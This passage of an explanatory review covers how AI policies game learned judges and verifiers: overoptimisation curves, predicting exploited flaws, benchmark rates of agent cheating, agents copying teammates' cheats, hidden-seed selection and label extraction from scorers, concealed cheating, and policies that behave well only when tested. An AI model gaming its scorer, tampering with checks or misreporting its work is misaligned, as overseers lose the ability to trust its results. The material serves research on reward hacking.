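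LM Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing, so one that submitted more was not treating the others unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try, and they disputed parts of the analysis. Even if the same rules apply to everyone, developers with the money to build 27 versions can gain more from them than developers who can afford only one.

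### Do competing developers build the same model?

A shared leaderboard might push developers to build the same kind of model. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) analyse developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as maths and coding. Each developer tries to maximise the number of comparisons it wins minus the cost of its investment.

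In one example, two developers compete in two equally important fields, such as maths and coding. Investment has diminishing returns. Each developer is a quarter as productive in its weaker field as in its stronger one, and the two have opposite strengths. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its stronger field and nothing in the other. Each wins two thirds of the comparisons in its stronger field and one third in its rival's. Another unit of investment costs 1/18 of the total prize. At the margin, investing in the stronger field earns exactly that much, but starting work in the weaker field would earn half as much.

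If both developers were equally productive in both fields, each would invest 1.25 units in maths and 1.25 in coding. They would spend two and a half times as much as before but, as in other contests for rank, they wouldn't win any more. Each would still win half of all comparisons. Users would benefit, though, because both models would be better at both subjects than the best specialist was at either.

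Raman and colleagues prove that developers with similar ways of turning investment into capabilities can end up with similar models, while large, lasting differences in what each finds easy to improve can keep their models different. But developers with very different methods may also converge if the leaderboard gives one capability much more weight, since each may find its own way to become good at it. The theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

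Raman and colleagues compared developers' best models in eight categories, using LM Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They first removed differences in overall strength and in how high scores tend to be in each category. After this adjustment, developers' strengths were about as similar as random reshuffling would produce, so there was little sign that they shared a single profile. Some developers did cluster, however. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in maths and coding, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different cluster.

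Some of these differences lasted, with 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category staying on the same side of average in every quarter. But overall specialisation has declined after rising at first. Developers also improved more where they were further behind, gaining about 5 more points at the next release for every extra 10 points by which they trailed the leader in a category. Chance would produce some catching up, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that this doesn't explain the whole pattern.

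The top of the leaderboard became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. Part of this narrowing could be due to the list getting longer, since fiftieth place is a higher relative position among 400 models than among 100. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader also rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

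Ratings alone can't show whether developers caught up by building more useful models or by learning what voters like. Usage data provide a partial check. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, usage spread more widely across developers as the leaderboard became more crowded. Raman and colleagues measured this with an effective number of developers, which is 2 if two developers share all usage equally and about 1.5 if one of them has 80%. It rose to 2.7 times its earlier level between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of LM Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the usage that the researchers could match to the leaderboard. However, OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and software chooses the model for some of its traffic. Customers may also have chosen models because of their place on the leaderboard, in which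 case their choices wouldn't be independent evidence of quality.

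## Which flaws does a model exploit when trained against a learned judge?

Visitors to LM Arena vote on finished models, but developers also need judgements while a model is still in training, and far more of them than people could supply. They therefore use a *learned judge*, a model that scores outputs in place of human graders. The agent here is the model in training, which researchers call the *policy*. It can end up gaming its judge without planning to, because the training algorithm makes whatever scored well more likely. The theory of strategic classification, by contrast, assumes an agent that studies the judge and plans a response.

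### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

One common kind of learned judge is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the last section's leaderboard formula on a different scale. If A leads by one point, people should prefer A 73% of the time.

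The policy then writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − λ × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(p/p₀), where p is the probability the policy now gives to an answer and p₀ is the probability it gave at the start. If a policy now gave only one answer, which it gave 1% of the time at the start, its KL would be 4.6. The number λ sets how heavily the developer penalises this movement.

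A policy trained against a learned judge exploits the judge's overestimates where the judge had little data to correct them. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of the starting policy's answers contains a certain phrase. If people compare 20,000 pairs of these answers to train the judge, the phrase appears about four times, which is too few for the judge to learn whether people like it. Its score for the phrase is then mostly a guess. If the score is too low, the policy drops the phrase and little changes, but if it is too high, training can spread the phrase from almost no answers to all of them.

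Many developers now replace human labels, or the reward model itself, with a general-purpose language model. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy then learns from one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots. A single score also hides differences between answers. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and the fabricated argument may be easier to produce.

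### The rise and fall of the true reward

To measure the damage, researchers have to know how good the answers really are, but having people grade every answer at every stage would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers that set the pattern for later studies, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller judges and checked the results with the gold model.

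The simplest method they tried was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the judge picks one. The policy itself doesn't change, but the chosen answers differ from typical ones, with a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of KL, the true reward follows

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the judge. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 10 answers then raises the true reward by 0.83 standard deviations, and the best of about 150 raises it by 1.00, which is the peak. With the best of 1,000 the gain is down to 0.95, and with the best of 60,000 it is 0.66. The judge's own scores keep rising throughout. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

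For reinforcement learning, which does change the policy, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls, but over a longer distance. Judges that were larger or trained on more data gave better results, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at about the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the judge sooner, although the researchers compared only these two sizes. The KL penalty worked like stopping early: it kept the policy closer to its starting point but gave no more true reward for a given distance.

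The paper attributes the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which the policy's answers leave the range that the judge learned from. Normally distributed noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall, because it would only make the real gains smaller than the gains in score. The paper also acknowledges that its set-up can't measure any difference between real labels and what people want, because it treats the gold model as right by definition.

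### What later work confirmed and changed

Later research confirmed that the effect is regular enough to predict. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion. The 2022 work had found no neat rule for how the amount of preference data affected the results. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula that includes this amount, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

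The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that, depending on the judge's errors, it can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The harm comes from errors that favour some answers over others. If a judge instead gives every answer two points too many, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring ones does no harm.

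The choice of true measure also affects the shape of the curve. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They used a hand-written formula, rather than a learned judge, to reward citations, legal jargon and length. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which often cut off the final line where the answer belonged. But if a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had already been close to guessing. A developer who tracked only that average could have missed that the model had mostly stopped answering.

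Developers who choose the judge that is most accurate on answers with known labels may not get the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models that reason in writing before giving a verdict with models that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but policies trained against them usually turned out worse. Some half-trained judges also gave better results than the finished versions. Using a larger judge did help, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The true reward in these experiments was again a learned model, so the results may partly depend on which answers that model scores highly.

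### Predicting the first flaw a policy exploits

These curves show how much a policy loses to its judge's flaws but not which flaw it will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict the flaw before training. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer maths problems. Its only reward was the verdict of a language model judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier researchers had found 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept.

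Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the rate at which the starting policy produces each kind by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They call the result the flaw's *exposure*. Multiplied by the 256 responses in each training step, it gives the expected number of rewards that the flaw will earn per step. One of their runs compared these two flaws:

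| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's responses | 1.40% | 1.87% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
| Expected rewards per step | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The policy produced flaw B more often, but flaw A had the higher exposure, and the policy exploited A first, from about step 60. In another run, the judge accepted one flaw 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the policy exploited the second because it produced that flaw 3.6 times as often.

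Both rates are easy to measure before training. Lyu and colleagues showed each judge the worthless answers on 471 problems and collected 4,000 responses from each starting policy. For each flaw, they then tracked the share of the policy's test answers that had the flaw and were wrong but accepted by the judge. They counted the flaw as exploited once this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks.

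The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither of the two rates that are multiplied to give exposure. Exposure also roughly predicted when a flaw would take hold. The policy had usually been rewarded for a flaw a few hundred times by then, so doubling the flaw's exposure roughly halved the time it took.

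Exposure had less of an advantage over acceptance rate in predicting whether a policy would exploit a flaw at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited flaw had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 94%. The judge's errors alone therefore show roughly which flaws a policy is likely to exploit, and the policy's habits help predict which one it will exploit first.

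A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that had extra training. The retrained judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it also accepted some kinds of worthless answer far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the retrained judge in all three runs and the original in only one. This agrees with the finding that a judge's score on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well it will work in training.

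The strongest evidence comes from ten further runs, for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training began. In six of them, they chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the two rates alone gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, they blocked one flaw with a fixed rule. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw would take over next in three of these runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none. Blocking the flaw that had taken over in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another replaced it.

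### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if the model solved it five to seven times. All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs involved hard problems. On easy problems, some flaws had an exposure as high as 9.4, about three times that of flaw A, and still didn't spread.

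The training algorithm, GRPO, is a likely explanation. The policy writes eight responses to each problem, and GRPO calculates a boost for each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a worthless answer is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, its boost is 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, the worthless answer's boost is only 0.54. On problems the policy can't solve, cheating is often the only way to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which might account for some of the difference.

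Models also exploit flaws in judges that are ordinary programs. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* by Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), models had to work out a rule such as "trains with a red car go east". The program checked only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the example, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction. Across all the models tested, models did this 40 times in the easier half of the levels and 458 times in the harder half. GPT-5-mini did it more often when it had more time to reason, with no cases at the lowest setting and 84 at the highest. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model. The copy trained against the original program learned the shortcut. The other copy was trained against a program that first renamed the trains, which makes a list useless but doesn't affect a real rule, and it didn't learn the shortcut.

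### How far the exposure result reaches

Lyu and colleagues had to add the flaws themselves, by mixing worthless answers into the policy's earlier training. These answers made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, but only 3% to 4% in six of the later runs. Without them, the policy produced any of the 14 kinds of flaw in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, even a judge that accepted every flawed response would reward only about eight in a 300-step run, whereas the winning flaws had needed at least 234 such rewards. The experiment therefore shows which flaw wins once a policy has several, but not how a policy acquires them, and a larger policy might find flaws that nobody has listed.

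Exposure also predicts only the first flaw to spread. In six runs, a second flaw spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. Once the first flaw appears in most of the policy's answers, it no longer sets an answer apart from the rest of its group, and only something the judge accepts more often can gain on it. Which flaw spreads therefore depends on the policy's habits early in training and more on the judge's errors later.

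All the evidence comes from one small policy, one type of maths problem and short training runs. Newer judges vary widely in how often they accept the worthless answers. A 35-billion-parameter judge from 2026 accepted one of them on 85% of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted each of them on at most 1.5%. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against the smaller judge, because even its most exposed flaw would have been rewarded too rarely to spread.

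### Agents that improve themselves by a judge's scores

A judge can also steer a system whose underlying model never changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI agents that reviewed contracts and rated code. One language model, the optimiser, rewrites an agent's instructions. A judge scores the agent's work, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring instructions.

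Some of the improvements were not real. In one loop, the optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that it filled its explanations with words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In another, a software bug had reversed some of the labels, so the judge marked correct warnings about missing tax clauses as errors. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A wrong label does limited damage in an ordinary test, but these labels caused the agent to lose a skill it already had.

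A third loop was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving scores, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. Because the original judge had scored too high, a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

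Wahi's team also tuned a code judge on 15 software directories, where it matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If it performed equally well on the original 15 in both tests, it matched only about 41% on the other 39. But human engineers rated only the first 15 directories. A language model tuned to imitate them rated the rest, so the 51.9% doesn't measure agreement with people. The gap may come from overfitting to the small tuning set, from differences between the engineers' ratings and the model's, or from both.

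In the same campaign, the team tried four rewrites of the judge's scoring guide, but none helped, and agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before its score instead of after, a gain of five directories out of 54 in a single run. That gain was also measured on a fixed test. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned first did better on fixed tests but usually did worse once a policy was trained against them. Wahi's figures don't show whether the revised judge would be harder to game.

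These are field notes from one team, and most of its tests had fewer than 20 cases. They are good evidence that such failures happen in working systems but provide little evidence of how often.

### How often current agents cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games the score for its work instead of doing the task. The most recent comparison of finished models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was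 using.

The next table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
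| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A capable model therefore need not cheat often, and cheating rates can differ greatly between models from the same company. The figures don't show why, because the test measures only how the finished agents behave. Developers may have used better judges in training, trained specifically against cheating, or done something else.

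Rates also depend heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents from early 2026 data-modelling problems, each with a shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. In one problem, the same customers or devices could appear in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up the answers instead of predicting them. The agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs overall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's figure is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6 percentage points, though GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.

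The two tests are too different to compare, so the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% on one and Claude Opus 4.6's 76.1% on the other is not evidence of rapid progress. A shortcut hidden in data is also harder to recognise as cheating than tampering with a scorer. Even so, the transcripts suggest that most of the agents noticed. In the runs that both of the study's AI judges classed as cheating, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned their own method.

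In another 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

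Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Publishers similarly copy pages that have ranked well, but most of these agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On new problems, with no earlier work to look at, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

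An agent produces a cheat more often after seeing an example from a teammate, even if the judge never accepts it. Lyu and colleagues measured how often a policy working alone produced a cheat, once, before training, but this rate can change within a single task when agents share their work.

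## Which results carry over to AI systems that optimise against other AI systems?

A policy being trained against a learned judge is in a similar position to a publisher writing for a search engine. Both are scored by a model fitted to data, and both drift towards whatever the score rewards. But the theory of strategic classification describes people and firms outside the designer's control, whereas an AI developer usually builds both the judge and the policy.

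| Ranking | AI training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Learned judge | Exact: a fitted score stands in for the target |
| Agent | Policy | Partial: the training algorithm makes the changes, so the policy needn't plan them |
| Cost of gaming | Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | Partial: the formula can be identical, but the developer sets the penalty |
| Retraining the ranker on gamed data | Updating the judge on the policy's new answers | Partial: the policy carries over what it learned from earlier judges |
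| Rivals for the same places | Usually none | Absent in ordinary training |
| A known goal, such as getting accepted | Whatever goal training produces, if any | Absent |

A KL penalty can limit a policy in the same way that gaming ability limited owners in the search engine example. Suppose a judge gives weight w to a feature of the policy's answers, such as how authoritative they sound, and that under the starting policy this feature follows a bell curve with variance v. Shifting the curve up by d raises the average score by wd and produces a KL divergence of d²/(2v). With a penalty of λ times the KL divergence, the best shift is wv/λ. An owner with gaming ability g inflated the feature by gw, so the policy behaves like an owner whose gaming ability is v/λ.

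A search engine can't make padding harder for publishers, but a developer can make gaming harder for a model by raising λ, the weight on the KL penalty. This also holds back honest improvement, because the penalty applies to both.

Having one policy instead of a crowd changes the kind of harm. In the search engine example, inflation spoiled the ranking only because some owners were better at it than others. If all of a policy's answers gain equally from an authoritative tone, the judge still ranks them correctly. But the developer also wants the answers to be good, and sounding more authoritative doesn't make them better. The results on unequal gaming ability become relevant again when someone compares models from different developers. The results on contests for rank mostly don't apply, because no rival responds. The GRPO algorithm compares eight answers with one another, but the same policy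 writes all eight.

The results on retraining assume that the data depend only on the current rule. Publishers roughly fit this assumption, since padding takes effort and they have no reason to continue once it stops working. But a policy that has learned to pad its answers may keep doing so under a new judge until further training removes the padding. Unlike a search engine, which cannot reset the web, the developer can make the assumption hold again by restarting from the original policy whenever the judge changes.

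A search engine also scores the same page that its readers will see. A developer scores a policy during training and testing but cares about how it behaves afterwards, and a policy that can detect a test may behave differently once the test is over. The standard models of strategic classification don't include this possibility.

### A proxy for a proxy

Developers often use one proxy to approximate another. People's ratings stand in for quality, and a judge's scores stand in for the ratings.

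Suppose that quality and ratings follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8, and that a developer picks the highest-rated of 100 answers. The highest of 100 ratings is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose the developer instead picks the answer that a judge scores highest, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the ratings. If the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, its scores correlate at 0.64 with quality, and the expected quality falls to 1.6. To reach 2.0 again, the developer would have to choose from about 700 answers.

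If the errors aren't independent, the same two correlations of 0.8 allow the judge's correlation with quality to be anything from 0.28 to 1. That correlation is lowest when the judge exaggerates the raters' mistakes and highest when it corrects them. Expected quality could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.5, and testing how well the judge agrees with the raters wouldn't show where in that range it falls.

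These figures also assume that quality and scores are jointly normal, so each extra point of score predicts the same gain in quality, however high the score. Rare, large errors break this assumption. For example, a judge's scores might have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, except that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 10 even though such answers are only average in quality.

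| Answers to choose from | Expected quality without the flaw | Chance that at least one answer has the flaw | Expected quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

The correlation over all answers is still 0.76, so an ordinary test of the judge would show little wrong.

Adversarial search does worse than this table suggests, because it learns from the scores instead of drawing answers at random, and so produces flawed answers more and more often. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes this happening in a system of nine AI agents that looked for better ways to train a model. Some agents privately ran the same method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result, so the number of attempts was much larger than it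 appeared. Others extracted correct answers from the scorer, without relying on lucky sampling, by submitting both possible labels for a hidden test example and noting which one scored higher.

### Does less evaluation mean more distortion?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking is unavoidable and gets worse as AI agents gain tools. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The evaluation rewards only some of these qualities. The agent's priorities combine what the evaluation rewards with the developer's own values, which the agent has partly adopted.

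Suppose all qualities matter equally, the two influences have equal weight, and a quality's level is the square root of the effort spent on it. A checked quality then counts for 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the agent's priorities, and an unchecked one counts for 0.5. The agent does best by putting four times as much effort into each checked quality as into each unchecked one, while the developer would prefer an equal split.

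Wang and Huang's first result is that some distortion of this kind always occurs when the evaluation misses something. The proof assumes that the evaluation checks at least one quality and that every quality gets some effort. It applies a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. The term "equilibrium" fits only loosely, because the evaluation never changes in the model. In the terms used for ranking, the distortion is the agent's best response to a fixed rule.

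Their second result, which also follows from the assumptions, concerns tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. If evaluators can add only five checks per tool, the share of qualities they cover falls from 91% to 10%, and it approaches zero as the number of tools grows.

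Wang and Huang then conclude from their first result that distortion must grow as coverage falls. But that result only compares the agent's effort with the ideal at a given level of coverage, so it doesn't show how distortion changes between levels, and the model provides a counterexample. The next table uses the numbers above to show how much total quality the developer loses compared with an equal split of effort.

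| Tools | Share of qualities checked | Loss if each check keeps the same weight | Loss if the checks' total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If each check keeps the same weight, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, then shrinks towards zero as coverage falls further. When only one quality in a hundred is checked, the agent spends some extra effort on that quality and splits the rest evenly, which is nearly what the developer wants. If the evaluation accounts for 90% of the agent's priorities instead of half, the loss still shrinks eventually, but only after peaking at about 42% when coverage is 9%.

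The last column shows that the claim would hold if the evaluation had the same total influence however little it covered. The few checked qualities would then absorb more and more of the agent's effort as coverage fell. This additional assumption may be realistic, since some training algorithms rescale rewards to a standard size, but Wang and Huang don't make it.

They also argue that a single overall score counts as only one check, however sophisticated the judge. This doesn't fit their own model, in which the agent adds all the rewards into one total. The distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the judge reports, so a single score that gave every quality its proper weight would cause none.

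The more useful part of the theory is an index that compares each quality's weight in the agent's priorities with its value to the developer. Unchecked qualities always have the lowest index. If raters reward pleasing answers more than accurate ones, the index is higher for pleasing the user than for accuracy, and the theory predicts flattery. A developer can estimate these weights before using the model. It is harder to measure how far an agent has adopted the developer's values. Wang and Huang suggest comparing how it behaves when it is being evaluated and when it is not, but an agent that always assumed it was being evaluated would behave the same in both cases and look perfectly aligned.

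*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, already uses both the sound and the unsound parts of Wang and Huang's work. It flags qualities that a set of tests neglects, which the first result supports. It also multiplies the predicted distortion by a factor that grows with the number of tools, which their proof doesn't justify. The library describes this factor as heuristic. With 10 tools the factor is about 6.6, so any quality with a predicted distortion above 0.15 gets the maximum value of 1.

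Wang and Huang also conjecture that a capable enough agent would put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that making the agent more capable could therefore leave the developer worse off.

### The judge's objective and the policy's goal

All of these models take the agent's goal as given. This is reasonable for applicants, who want to be accepted. But a policy's goal, if it has one, is a product of training, and the developer may not know what it is.

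*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and its objective is called the *base objective*, which here is the judge's score. Most trained models may not be optimisers, just as a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. But training could produce a model that is an optimiser, called a *mesa-optimiser*, with its own *mesa-objective*.

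The judge's scores may differ from what the developer wants, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. The policy's goal may also differ from the judge's scores, which is a failure of *inner alignment*. Suppose a policy is trained to find doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. Even a flawless judge will give the same rewards to a policy that seeks doors as to one that seeks red things. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, so a better judge can't fix the problem without more varied training mazes.

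A publisher also changes its behaviour when the ranker changes, whereas a trained policy keeps acting on what it has learned even after scoring stops. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about a policy that has learned what the base objective is but scores well on it only as a means to some other goal. Such a policy would do well whenever it detected that it was being trained or tested, so its scores would be weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

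Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and they say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood. The experiments on learned judges don't settle the matter, because a policy can exploit its judge without having high scores as its goal. A policy may also have learned the wrong goal even if it never exploits its judge.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

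Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward harmful behaviour. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to make forecasts and scores them by their squared error against what happens. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probability. But this guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual chance of a run is

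p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

When the forecast chance of a bank run is 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance matches it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points, or self-fulfilling. The scoring rule gives forecasts of 10% and 90% the same expected score, because a bank that is probably safe is as predictable as one that will probably collapse. A forecast of 100% gets the best expected score, although it is slightly too high and makes a run almost certain.

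Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the best-scoring forecast isn't honest. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but only by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this in general.

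The forecast a system learns depends on how the developer trains it. Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) compare several training methods in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Ordinary training on observed outcomes adjusts the forecast to fit what happened and ignores the forecast's influence on it. The forecast therefore tends to settle at a fixed point, which corresponds to a stable point in performative prediction. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. The system has no incentive to cause a run, but a first forecast above 60% can still lead to one. Checking the 90% forecast against outcomes would then show that it was accurate.

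When a method tries out different forecasts and reinforces whichever scores best, as some reinforcement learning does, the forecast's effect on the outcome also influences what the method learns. In the example, such methods lead to a forecast of 100%, although a search that starts near zero may stop at about 3%. An outer loop of selection, like the one Krueger and colleagues studied in recommender systems, can create the same incentive by accident. They tried to remove it by rotating the learners, which worked in small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

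Asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision isn't enough to remove a forecast's influence, as Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose a certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. If the forecaster honestly reports both numbers, the hospital gives extra care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital sticks with ordinary care. Only the 90% forecast can then be checked, and its expected squared error is 0.09. The lie improves the score because it is easier to predict whether a patient will die when the chance is 90% than when it is 20%.

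Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other. For each decision, the hospital considers only the more hopeful of the two forecasts. Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% would die with extra care. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives extra care, and the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.16 while its rival's is 0.72. Switching therefore improves its score, so the joint lie can't last. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable decision no longer helps either, because it makes the rival's forecast more accurate too. This contest, in which the total score is fixed, removes an incentive to manipulate, unlike the competition for rank that made publishers waste effort.

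Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital makes the decision it would make if it knew the truth. The forecasts for that decision are honest, but those for rejected decisions may not be. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can give the guarantee without building in preferences about the outcomes, so training is unlikely to produce the right incentive by chance.

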